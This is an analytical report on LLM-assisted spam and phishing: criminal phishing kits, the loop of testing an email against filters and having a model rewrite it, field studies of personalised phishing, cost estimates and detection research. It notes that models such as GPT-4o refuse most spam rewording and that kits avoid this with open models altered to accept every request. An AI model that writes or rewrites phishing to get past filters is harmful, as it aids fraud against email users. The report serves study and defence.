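LLMs wrote much more of the spam than of the BEC, even though a single BEC email can bring in six figures. One reason may be that the people behind BEC had less use for LLMs. A criminal who already spends hours reading a victim's mailbox saves little time by having a model write the last three sentences, whereas a spammer who wants a thousand versions of an advertisement saves a great deal. BEC emails can also be very short ("Are you at your desk?"), which gives a detector little to work with, so part of the gap could come from how it was measured.

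Analysing the wording of emails also misses other uses of LLMs. In August 2025, Microsoft detected a campaign against US organisations that tried to steal passwords with an image file containing disguised code. According to Sublime Security, Microsoft concluded that an LLM had written the code, partly because it was far more elaborate than necessary and used strangely descriptive names throughout. A month earlier, Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors on the study, was reported as saying that AI-written spam wasn't something to panic over "yet", as long as the emails remained text-based and didn't use more complex deception.

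### More AI-written mail is not the same as more harm

When spammers have a model write the advertisements they used to write themselves, the share of AI-written spam rises even if nobody receives more spam or loses more money. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* describes a detector that the company ran on email in general, where the share of AI-written messages was also rising. Some of the increase among criminals therefore probably reflects the general growth in people's use of models. Because honest people use them too, a filter can't treat LLM prose as strong evidence of spam.

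The FBI's figures come closer to measuring harm, but they are hard to reconcile with the study. The bureau linked AI to only about 1% of BEC losses in 2025. If AI-written attacks had caused losses in proportion to their 14% share, the total would have been about $430 million, fourteen times as much. The most likely explanation, which the FBI itself gave, is that victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. LLM-written BEC emails may also have been less successful than the others, perhaps because less skilled criminals sent them. There isn't enough evidence in the complaints or the study to tell.

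*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found in an experiment that tailoring emails to the recipient almost tripled clicks compared with generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. This suggests that personalization may matter more than a model's prose.

Some of the most alarming recent numbers measure only volume. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) describes a service that advertises openly on the messaging app Telegram, charges between $600 and $1,500, and personalises each email. SC Media attributes the growth in the service's attacks largely to AI. An increase of 1,380% means nearly fifteen times as many attacks as a year earlier, which is more dramatic if the service started from a million attacks than from a thousand. A new criminal service can also grow that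 fast by finding customers, whether or not it uses a language model.

### What the criminal tools offer

A phishing kit is ready-made software or a rented service for running phishing campaigns. These kits existed long before LLMs, but since 2025 their sellers have been adding AI features, and security companies have been reporting on the additions. The reports are useful but may overstate what the kits can do, because sellers want criminals to believe the kits work and security companies want their customers to worry about them.

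Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a $5,000 kit that looks like marketing software and has an AI assistant that writes emails and suggests improvements. The seller guaranteed delivery to inboxes at Gmail, Outlook and other large providers. No seller could honestly guarantee that, because the providers can change their filters at any time. Varonis relied largely on advertisements and screenshots, and gave no delivery figures.

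InboxPrime AI costs less. According to Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025), the developer first rented it out and then, in November 2025, began selling the source code for $1,000. The user picks a subject, language, length and tone from menus, and the kit writes the email. It can also vary each copy by swapping words and phrases in a template, a method much older than LLMs. About 1,300 people belonged to the network around the kit. Abnormal AI took this as a sign of a highly active user base, but some members may never have used the kit.

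Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) is the most informative report because its researchers got access to the phishing kit and tried it. Bluekit advertised more than 40 imitation websites, voice cloning and an AI assistant with a choice of several well-known models. Only the default model worked for the researchers, a version of the open Llama model altered so that it would not refuse requests. The commercial models needed additional setup that the researchers didn't have. Given a detailed brief for a phishing email to an executive, the assistant produced an outline with placeholders for the important parts and text that still needed cleaning up. The researchers had expected something close to a finished attack. Varonis had also hoped to catch Bluekit in a live campaign but described none.

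Varonis noted that Bluekit's developer was adding features quickly, so one disappointing test in April doesn't show what the kit could do by the end of the year. In October, Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) warned that Bluekit was giving more criminals access to such tools. Maundrill (2026), in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*, reported on a new competitor, Athena StealthRoute, a rented phishing service with its own "AI Studio".

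### Test, rewrite, test again

Some kits also help users check, before the real mailing, whether a filter will block an email, and their methods differ considerably.

InboxPrime AI examines a draft for features that often trigger filters and suggests corrections. This resembles Lowd and Meek's passive attacks. The kit's checker is a stand-in for the real filter, so its advice is useful only to the extent that the two behave alike. SpamGPT runs an active attack. It sends test emails to accounts that the attacker controls and checks whether they reached the inbox, but according to Varonis, the operator makes any changes by hand.

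TheMailer, a $6,000 kit, automates that last step as well. It tests an email against spam filters and has a model rewrite it until it gets through, according to research by Varonis that Udinmwen (2026) reported in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*. It also removes patterns typical of machine writing. If that works, TheMailer's emails will be hard to count with the method Hao and colleagues used.

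Graham-Cumming's 10,000-message experiment of 2004 had the same basic loop. The table compares it with the newer kits.

| | POPFile experiment, 2004 | Kits of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tests went | The victim's own inbox | The attacker's test accounts (SpamGPT) or a built-in checker (InboxPrime AI) |
| When the result came back | When the victim's mail program loaded a remote image | As soon as the software had checked |
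| What changed between tests | Random words added to the same message | Potentially the whole text |
| What the attacker had at the end | Words that worked on one person's filter | A message that passed one test |

Attackers can use test accounts to find a version that works before they send anything to the victim. Wittel and Wu foresaw the use of such accounts in 2004, but spammers at the time had no easy way to produce a new version that still made sense.

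The number of tests depends on how often a new version gets through. If each attempt has an independent probability q of passing, then

expected number of tests = 1 / q

In the passive part of Graham-Cumming's experiment, 0.04% of the padded messages passed the filter, so a spammer adding random words would have needed an average of 2,500 attempts to get one through. If a fluent rewrite passed one time in five, it would take an average of five attempts, and ten attempts would get at least one message through about 89% of the time. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, and the reports on SpamGPT and InboxPrime AI don't give a measured one. But even at a much lower rate, rewriting messages until one passes would take far less effort than it used to, because software does all the work.

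A BEC fraudster could recover TheMailer's $6,000 price far more easily than a pharmacy spammer could. One successful fraud would pay for the kit twenty times over at the FBI's average of about $123,000 per BEC complaint. A spammer on a 50% commission would have had to send about 1.5 billion messages to earn $6,000 at the sales rate of Storm's pharmacy campaign.

The new loop teaches attackers less than the old one did. The earlier attackers ended up with good words that they could reuse against the same filter. When a model is told only that its draft was blocked, the feedback doesn't identify the phrase responsible, so the model changes a lot at once and the attacker may never learn which change worked. This hardly matters to an attacker who needs a single convincing invoice, but if an attacker sends the successful version to a million people, users will start reporting it and the filter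 will learn to recognise it, as before.

An email that passes the attacker's test may still be blocked when it is sent to the victim. The test account has no history with the supplier whose invoice the email imitates, and the victim's employer may have its own filter on top of the provider's. Unlike a built-in checker, testing on a real service also leaves every blocked draft on the provider's servers, where it can serve as training data.

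Rewriting also can't help if the filter blocked the email because of something other than its text. When the problem is a link to a known phishing site or a sender with a bad reputation, q is close to zero for every version, however many the model writes. SpamGPT's operators can respond to a failed test by changing the text or switching mail servers, so its developer evidently didn't expect wording alone to be enough.

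## Does personalised phishing written by a model deceive more people, and what does it cost?

A phishing email that gets past the filter must still persuade the recipient to do what it asks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* is the first large experiment on whether language models can make emails more persuasive by personalising each one. Stefan Czybik and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They sent simulated phishing to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. About 3.9% of recipients clicked on the link in a generic email, compared with 10.0% when language models had personalised it and 24.2% when a person had.

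### From an email address to a tailored message

The researchers started with only a list of email addresses, as an outside attacker might. For each address, a program searched the web and downloaded the top five pages. A small Llama model extracted details about the person, a DeepSeek model turned them into a profile, and a Phi model chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. All three were open models and ran on a single graphics processor, so no chatbot company could see or refuse the requests. Most of the emails concerned university business, such as conference invitations and offers of collaboration.

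The search found public information about 4,010 employees. The models wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of them, a senior researcher wrote personalised emails by hand to 100, and the remaining 600 got a generic email for comparison. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. The 3,731 employees about whom the search found nothing all got generic emails. About half of the generic emails were a password-reset notice written by a person, and the rest were a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

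| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The published 10.0% is the number of clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent, whereas the other rates are based only on delivered emails. The model's generic email did no better than the person's, so fluent writing alone gave no advantage here.

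The researchers exempted the server that sent these emails from the university's spam filter, so the click rates measure how often people clicked once an email had reached them. The exemption may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to the attacks, but that result comes from one filter and one campaign.

The university also warned its employees that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete suspicious emails without clicking. Czybik and colleagues reasonably expect that people who weren't warned would click more often.

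### Nearly three times as many clicks, or nearly twice?

The study reports a 2.74-fold advantage for personalised emails. That matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including those written by humans, divided by the rate for generic emails (10.8% / 3.9%). For personalised emails written by models, the factor is about 2.6.

Even that is probably too high, because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Most recipients of generic mail had no public information online, and only 3.6% of them clicked. Among the employees who received generic mail but did have public information, 32 of 547 clicked, or 5.9%. The click rate for personalised mail was about 1.8 times that. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from the subject of the emails. The generic password notice, unlike an invitation to collaborate, closely resembled one from the university's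 earlier phishing training.

The researchers also divided the people with public information into three groups of about equal size by the length of their profiles. The models' emails were least convincing to the people with the longest profiles, even though the models had the most information about them.

| Public information | Clicked on generic mail | Clicked on mail personalised by models |
|---|---|---|
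| Little | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) |
| Medium | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) |
| A lot | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) |

Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. Given only a few facts, a model repeated them in a short, specific email, but given many, it paraphrased and drifted towards other topics. The most frequent words in the email hardly overlapped with those in the profile for 70% of emails to people with a lot of public information and 65% of emails to people with little. That difference seems too small to explain why the click rate halved.

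People with long profiles might also be more cautious. They clicked on generic mail about as often as the others, which counts against this, although the groups were small. They may still have been wary of these particular emails, since well-known academics probably receive many dubious conference invitations.

A phisher doesn't need to know much about someone to personalise an email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write phishing emails based on the Instagram posts of 200 people. Ten to fifteen posts per person supplied most of the useful information, and a typical email used only one or two real details. Volunteers found these emails less suspicious than real phishing, but the researchers never sent the emails to the people whose posts were used.

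### What a click leaves out

In the Braunschweig experiment, a click led straight to a page explaining the exercise. So a click shows that the email persuaded someone to open a link, but not that they would have typed in a password or that a criminal could have made money from it.

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, also measured the next step. They worked with a large American university that sent simulated phishing to 9,129 employees, including student workers. The emails bypassed the filters and appeared to come from inside the university, as if an intruder had taken over an account. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. Everyone who received a given version got the same text, apart from details such as names.

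| Pretext | Clicked | Share of clickers who then entered data |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.5% | 50% |
| Glasses for a coming solar eclipse | 8.4% | 39% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.7% | 23% |

Overall, 1,052 people clicked, and 463 of them (44%) entered data. The supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, and the people who clicked on it were about twice as likely to enter a password. Two campaigns with the same click rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

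The choice of pretext mattered much more than who wrote the email. GPT-4's versions drew clicks from 12.2% of recipients and the professional's from 10.9%, a gap small enough to be chance. GPT-4 did clearly better with the eclipse-glasses pretext (10.3% against 6.7%), but that result compares only two texts.

### Why volunteers clicked so much more often

Some smaller studies report much higher click rates. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, recruited 112 people around a university and asked them about their hobbies, favourite brands and newsletters. Between 30% and 44% clicked on emails that GPT-4 had written from those answers, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote by following a set of persuasion rules.

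In their next experiment, with 101 volunteers, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) also automated the search for personal information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that 54% of recipients clicked on emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written without human help, the same share as for human experts' emails, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The automated search found accurate and useful information about 88% of the targets.

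The model and the experts did about equally well, but with only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also favoured the model, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the model wrote a separate one for each person. At Braunschweig, the researcher wrote individual emails using the same kind of information the models had, and did more than twice as well.

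The study with the most alarming headline was also the smallest. In September 2026, Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported that researchers at Brigham Young University had found AI-written messages "fooled people 28% of the time", compared with 21% for human-written ones. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024), which appeared in a journal that August, measured only what people said they would click. Twenty-five people each ranked twelve printed text messages and marked the point above which they would intend to click. The human-written messages came from students who had about fifteen minutes to write up to four each. The paper describes the difference as uncertain, with a plausible range from 3 points in favour of the students to 16 points in favour of GPT-4.

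| Study | People | What they expected | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | A phishing exercise | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | Nothing in particular | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Heiding and colleagues, first study | 112 | No mention of phishing | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, automated study | 101 | Targeted marketing emails | 54% | 54% |
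| Francia and colleagues | 25 | Messages to rank | 28% (intended) | 21% (intended) |

Expectations probably explain much of the spread. The volunteers in the automated study had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails for a $5 gift card, so they were expecting emails that matched their interests. The Braunschweig employees had instructions not to click. Employees in general seem to click much less than volunteers. When Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees with simulated phishing, 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the email.

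The rise from GPT-4's 30–44% to Claude's 54% is also weak evidence of how quickly models are improving, because the emails and the recipients' information had changed as well. The Braunschweig figure is the best guide to what a criminal could expect from strangers, but it is probably out of date. The models were small, and the researchers got better profiles from ChatGPT in an informal trial. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading ones. A better model could well beat the human's 24.2%, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound for such models, because the human had just seven minutes per target.

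### Thirty cents a click

Personalised phishing worked long before language models. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about the target's social contacts raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. Such attacks were rare because they took a lot of labour, and models make the biggest difference by reducing that labour.

The Braunschweig study gives the cost as about $0.03 per email, but also as a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, which is about $0.045 per person. The itemised costs support the lower figure. Web searches cost $20 and 50 hours on a rented graphics processor cost about $100, for a total of about $120 for 4,010 emails. The study doesn't itemise the $150.

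At 3 cents an email and a click rate of 10%,

cost per click = $0.03 / 0.10 = $0.30

Some of those people would have clicked on a generic email anyway. If generic mail costs practically nothing to write, the cost of each click gained by personalising is

cost per extra click = $0.03 / (0.10 − 0.039) = $0.49

In the fairer comparison, with people who also had public information, an extra click costs about two-thirds of a dollar. On the $150 budget, the 330 clicks cost $0.45 each. These differences hardly matter to someone hoping to steal hundreds of dollars.

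Human phishers cost between 9 and 55 times as much per click as the models. Heiding and colleagues valued a phisher's time at either $34.55 an hour, the average American wage, or $5.47, the average Russian one. With seven minutes of work per email and a 24.2% click rate, labour costs about $16.60 or $2.60 per click.

Paying a person can be the better choice when targets are few and valuable, even though each click costs more. Suppose a phisher has a list of 100 accountants who can approve large payments. The models would get about 10 clicks for $3, and a person at the lower wage would get about 24 for $64, so the 14 extra clicks cost a little over $4 each. Reported losses average about $123,000 per BEC complaint, so the person is easily worth paying. Automated personalisation makes more sense when there are thousands of possible victims and none is worth seven minutes of a person's time.

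Three cents is still far too expensive for old-fashioned spam, since it is nearly 400 times the reported cost of delivering one of the Storm botnet's pharmacy advertisements.

### From clicks to profit

When the automated study appeared in a journal, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, claimed that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The calculation starts from

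income per email = click rate × share of clicks that bring in money × income per victim

The researchers took the revenue per victim, $136, from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for the share of phishing clicks that bring in money, so they used 2.35%, the median rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. With their volunteers' click rate of 54%, each email brings in about $1.73. The costs are 4 cents for the model, 1 cent for domains and, at the lower wage, 9 cents for a minute of the phisher's time.

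The phisher also has to build the software, which they estimated would take 260 hours and cost $16,120. To recover that, the phisher would have to target about 10,200 people. But this number depends heavily on the click rate. At the 10% that Czybik and colleagues measured among employees, each email would bring in only $0.32, and the phisher would need about 90,000 targets. A phisher could instead buy a ready-made kit. InboxPrime AI's developer charged $1,000 for the source code of one. At that price and a 10% click rate, the phisher would break even after roughly 5,600 emails, provided the kit personalised them equally well.

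The economic model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this makes all their profit estimates too high. The factor of 50 is therefore much less certain than the underlying finding that a language model can do in under a minute, for a few cents, what took the researchers 34 minutes by hand.

### Why a scammer might want to sound unconvincing

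Scammers kept sending emails from supposed Nigerian princes offering a share of a fortune even after the emails became a joke. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that the crude story helps the scammer because it drives away people who would never have paid.

Sending the first email costs almost nothing. The main expense, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains, is dealing with the people who answer it, some of whom realise what is going on and drop out without paying. Herley compares them to a filter's false positives. The scammer's profit is

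profit = victims × income per victim − replies × cost of handling a reply

Suppose a plausible email brings 1,000 replies, 12 of them from people who will eventually pay, and an absurd one brings 100 replies, 10 of them from people who will pay. Each victim pays $2,000, and answering each person costs $20 in labour. These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Cost of handling a reply | Profit from the plausible email | Profit from the absurd email |
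|---|---|---|
| $20 (a person answers) | $4,000 | $18,000 |
| $0.10 (a model answers) | $23,900 | $19,990 |

In this example, the absurd email finds fewer victims but earns more if a person has to answer the replies. The plausible email earns more once handling a reply costs less than about $4.44. A model can answer for ten cents, so replies from sceptics cost almost nothing.

Cheaper replies also make more people worth pursuing. If each reply costs a scammer $20 and each victim pays $2,000, at least 1 reply in 100 must lead to a payment for the scammer to break even. At ten cents per reply, 1 in 20,000 is enough. Herley calculated that when victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall a thousandfold, because the scammer has to be much more selective. Automated replies would remove much of the protection that this selectivity gives potential victims.

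Herley's argument is an economic model, and it doesn't prove that scammers chose their stories for this reason. It also fits password theft less well than some other frauds, because a fake login page collects passwords without anyone answering questions, so the thief had little reason to put off sceptics. In frauds that do need a long conversation, a language model has to keep the victim's trust throughout, which is harder than writing one good email.

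### When writing costs almost nothing

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The rate varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate that prices fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

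Of the 3 cents per email at Braunschweig, about 2.5 cents went to running the models and half a cent to web searches. If the cost of running the models falls 13-fold in a year, it will be about 0.2 cents by the end of that year. It would take less than five months to drop below the 1 cent that Heiding and colleagues allowed for domains. Benchmark scores don't measure phishing, but even a much slower decline would soon make the writing one of the smaller expenses. A phisher could also keep spending 3 cents and use a better model, which might bring the click rate closer to the human's 24%.

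The cost of writing phishing emails already matters little. If 10% of emails get a click and 2.35% of clicks bring in money, a phisher needs about 426 emails per victim. Generating them costs around $13, and the domains cost another $4. If the writing became free, the phisher would save $13 on a victim who brings in $136.

The other costs depend much less on the price of AI. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a new domain costs $1 and can send about 100 emails before filters start to block it, so a million emails would need 10,000 domains. Reusing domains saves money but gives the defender something to recognise. Czybik and colleagues noted that their own campaign reused sender names, which a filter could have used as a reliable signal. A phisher who sends from established accounts instead has to open, buy or steal them, and replace them when the provider shuts them down.

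The cost of moving the stolen money is probably the hardest to reduce. The phisher needs a bank account that investigators can't trace to them, often in somebody else's name, and has to empty it before the bank can reverse the payment. If the account providers kept a fifth of the $136, they would cost about $27 per victim, twice the cost of writing all 426 emails.

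## Can a filter still recognise phishing from its text?

Retraining filters worked against spam padded with words typical of legitimate email because spammers kept reusing the same words. Software that writes a new email for every recipient repeats itself much less, so a filter that uses only the text has to rely on whatever phishing emails have in common and legitimate emails lack. If language models can remove that difference, more training data won't help.

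### How much the two kinds of mail differ

In a naive Bayes filter, a word is evidence only if it is more common in one kind of mail than in the other. If "verify" appears in 20% of phishing emails and 2% of legitimate ones, its weight is ln(0.20 / 0.02), or about 2.3. If phishers rewrite their emails so that only 3% contain the word, the weight falls to about 0.4, and at 2% it is zero. Retraining the filter makes its estimate of the weight more accurate but can't increase the weight itself.

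A filter can also look at combinations of words. "New", "bank" and "details" might each be equally common in fraudulent and legitimate mail, while the phrase "new bank details" is much more common in fraud. Naive Bayes may therefore fail while a filter that considers word order still works.

There is also a limit that applies to every filter that sees only the text, however good it is. Let P(x) be the share of phishing emails whose text is x, and Q(x) the share of legitimate emails with that text. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of mail is

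TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 1 if no text ever appears in both kinds of mail, and 0 if every text is equally common in both. Suppose half of all emails are phishing. The best possible filter assigns each text to whichever kind of mail contains it more often, and is wrong only when the text came from the other kind. This gives

lowest possible error = ½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = (1 − TV) / 2

The table shows an invented example with only four kinds of text.

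| Text of the email | Legitimate mail | Crude phishing | Phishing reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to close an account | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| Asks the reader to log in | 8% | 30% | 25% |
| Asks for payment of an invoice | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Asks an ordinary business question | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The crude phishing differs from legitimate mail by 38, 22, 0 and 60 percentage points. Half the sum is 60, so TV is 0.60 and the lowest possible error is 20%. A filter reaches this error if it blocks the threats and the login requests. It then misses 30% of the phishing and blocks 10% of the legitimate mail. After the rewording, TV is 0.30 and the lowest possible error is 35%. The best filter now also blocks every invoice, which brings the legitimate mail it blocks to 30%, and it still misses 40% of the phishing.

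Nobody can calculate TV for real email, because almost every message is unique. The formula still shows why evidence from outside the text is useful. Adding the sender's record to the wording in x can increase TV but never reduce it.

Phishers can't eliminate the distance between their messages and legitimate mail without giving something up, because they must eventually ask for a click, a payment or a secret. In the example, phishing that exactly matched legitimate mail would consist mostly of ordinary business questions, which earn the phisher nothing unless a request follows. Graham made much the same argument about sales pitches in 2002.

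But honest senders ask for these things too. If a phisher sent nothing but fake invoices, TV would rise to 0.80 and the best filter would be wrong only 10% of the time, but it would do this by blocking every real invoice, which no company would accept.

*SoK* measures how far models close the gap between phishing and legitimate mail. A program scored emails for pairs of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and scarcity. In human-written mail, every pair scored higher in phishing than in legitimate messages. In LLM-written mail, only 2 of the 21 pairs did, and by very little, while 12 scored slightly higher in legitimate messages. Models had made the phishing more persuasive, but for most pairs they had made the legitimate mail even more persuasive.

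An email's requests were a better clue. SecureNet was the best academic detector in the same review, and PhishingV3 was the best commercial one. Among the LLM-written phishing emails that SecureNet caught, those that PhishingV3 missed were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to press the reader to act urgently than those it also caught. They were also less likely to mention logging in or to ask for information, but a conversational style made no significant difference. This supports the argument that phishing is recognisable by what it asks for, but it also suggests that a phisher can get past at least one detector by asking more gently.

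### Rewording twenty-year-old spam

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested how much rewording helps a spammer. They took 2,399 spam emails, about twenty years old, from SpamAssassin's public collection and prepared two versions of each. One kept the original headers, apart from anonymised addresses and a new date, and the other kept only basic header fields such as the sender, date and subject. They then ran the emails through SpamAssassin with its default settings.

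The researchers set aside every email that the filter let through at this stage. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reworded the rest to sound less aggressive and less like spam, without changing the links. For comparison, a simple program replaced typical spam words, from a list of more than 750, with milder ones.

| Spam that got past the filter | Full headers | Basic headers only |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 904 of 2,361 (38.3%) | 1,902 of 2,091 (91.0%) |
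| Blocked at first, then changed by word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |
| Blocked at first, then reworded by the model | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

The model did far better than word replacement, as Graham would have predicted in 2003. But the 73.7% figure applies to only 137 emails, which came from the small minority that the filter could recognise with almost no headers. Across all the spam with basic headers, rewording raised the share that got past the filter from 91.0% to 95.8%.

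With full headers, rewording raised the share from 38.3% to 42.8%. Stripping the headers from the same collection let through much more spam than rewording did. The model changed only the body of each email, so the headers probably gave the filter enough evidence to keep blocking most of the reworded spam. Spammers can't strip their headers this way because mail servers add routing information as they pass a message along, so 9.4% is the more realistic figure. The two columns contain different sets of emails, though, so they aren't exactly comparable.

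Neither figure is a good estimate for a modern provider. The default filter was weak, letting through 38% of very old spam before anyone had reworded it. Josten and Weis acknowledged that the age of the emails and the choice of filter might explain some of their results. They don't describe training the filter on anybody's own mail or retraining it on the reworded spam.

In the same experiment, rewording cost 0.17 cents per email. GPT-3.5 refused to reword about a fifth of the emails, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. A criminal can avoid such refusals by using an open model altered to accept every request, such as the default model in Bluekit.

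### Training on phishing that models wrote

The obvious remedy for a filter that has never seen LLM-written phishing is to train it on some. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, tried this with classifiers of several sizes. They took human-written mail from public archives and produced new versions of it with commercial models from companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. The table gives the accuracy of four of the classifiers. ModernBERT, T5 and Phi-4 mini are pretrained language models that they adapted to sort mail. They designed the small network themselves and meant it to run quickly on an ordinary mail server.

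| Classifier | Trained and tested on human-written mail | Trained on human-written, tested on LLM-written mail | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.2% | 87.3% | 99.0% |
| T5 | 98.9% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 99.1% | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| Small network | 97.6% | 89.6% | 97.0% |

Training on both kinds of mail recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, except in Phi-4 mini. Similarly, Lowd and Meek found that retraining undid almost all the damage from good-word attacks.

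For the small network, the drop in the middle column came almost entirely from false alarms rather than missed phishing. The network caught 98.3% of the LLM-written phishing, but only 82.3% of the messages it flagged were phishing. Those figures imply that it flagged about 18% of the legitimate messages. The LLM-written collection included thousands of legitimate messages, and a classifier trained only on human writing may have treated their style as a sign of phishing.

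The conditions were much easier than those on a real mail server. Most of the legitimate mail in the archives came from Enron, an energy company whose emails from the early 2000s are public, so a classifier could do well partly by telling old mail from new. Eskandarian and colleagues also drew the LLM-written training and test emails from the same collection, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would handle emails from a model absent from the training data. Close to half of the test messages were phishing, a far higher share than in an inbox.

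The benchmark in *SoK* is a better test of how detectors handle mail from unfamiliar models. It tests ten published or commercial detectors, without extra training, on mail from several LLMs. Nine of the ten did worse on LLM-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The two sets of mail came from different sources, so differences other than who wrote them may explain some of the drop.

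SecureNet's score also depended on which model wrote the phishing emails, even when they were produced the same way. It scored 0.64 on emails from Llama and Ministral, 0.35 on those from GPT-5.4 and 0.19 on those from Claude. A good result against one model is therefore weak evidence of how the filter will do against another, and phishers can switch models.

Some studies have tested their classifiers on very little LLM-written mail. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) used 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. The researchers picked them by hand from about 300, many of which were unconvincing because of the models' safety rules. If a classifier caught 84 of the 88, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Criminals with unrestricted models would also probably write different emails.

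### Using a language model as the filter

A mail provider can ask a general-purpose language model whether an email is phishing without first training it on labelled mail. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested this with three models that newer ones have since replaced. On 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%.

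The results looked worse on a set of 200 emails in which only 20 were phishing. Between 34% and 84% of the emails the models flagged were phishing, depending on the model and the instructions.

GPT-4o, Claude and Grok still caught most phishing emails when only the wording had changed. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business English. GPT-4o then missed 8 of them, Claude missed 24 and Grok missed none. Grok's perfect result is less impressive because, in a separate test, it also flagged 24.1% of legitimate English emails, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude.

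Claude's false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to 24.1%, when the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. They used machine translation, so Claude might raise fewer false alarms on real mail in those languages. If the result holds, though, such a filter would be much less useful to companies outside the English-speaking world.

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, used a larger collection. They started with 3,300 real emails, including 300 from private inboxes, and had a language model write six new versions of each, for a total of 23,100 emails. About a third were legitimate. They then used Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen-2.5-72B to sort the emails into phishing, spam and legitimate mail.

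Gemini labelled 33 phishing emails as legitimate and 398 legitimate emails as phishing, a false-positive rate of about 5%. Qwen mostly erred the other way, labelling 1,190 phishing emails as legitimate and 29 legitimate emails as phishing. A provider choosing between them would have to decide which kind of error it could better tolerate.

Both models were better at spotting phishing when they also saw the sender, links and attachment names. Gemini's false alarms on legitimate mail fell from 398 to 215, and the number of phishing emails it mistook for legitimate mail fell from 33 to 13. However, a language model had made up many of these details, and the researchers' rules allowed only deceptive or invented domains in the phishing versions. Real phishing sent from a hijacked account or through a genuine file-sharing service would not have that clue.

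The models were far worse at recognising ordinary spam. Gemini identified only 29% of it and classified most of the rest as legitimate. This makes sense if spam is mail that the recipient never agreed to receive, since an advertisement usually reads the same whether or not the recipient signed up for it.

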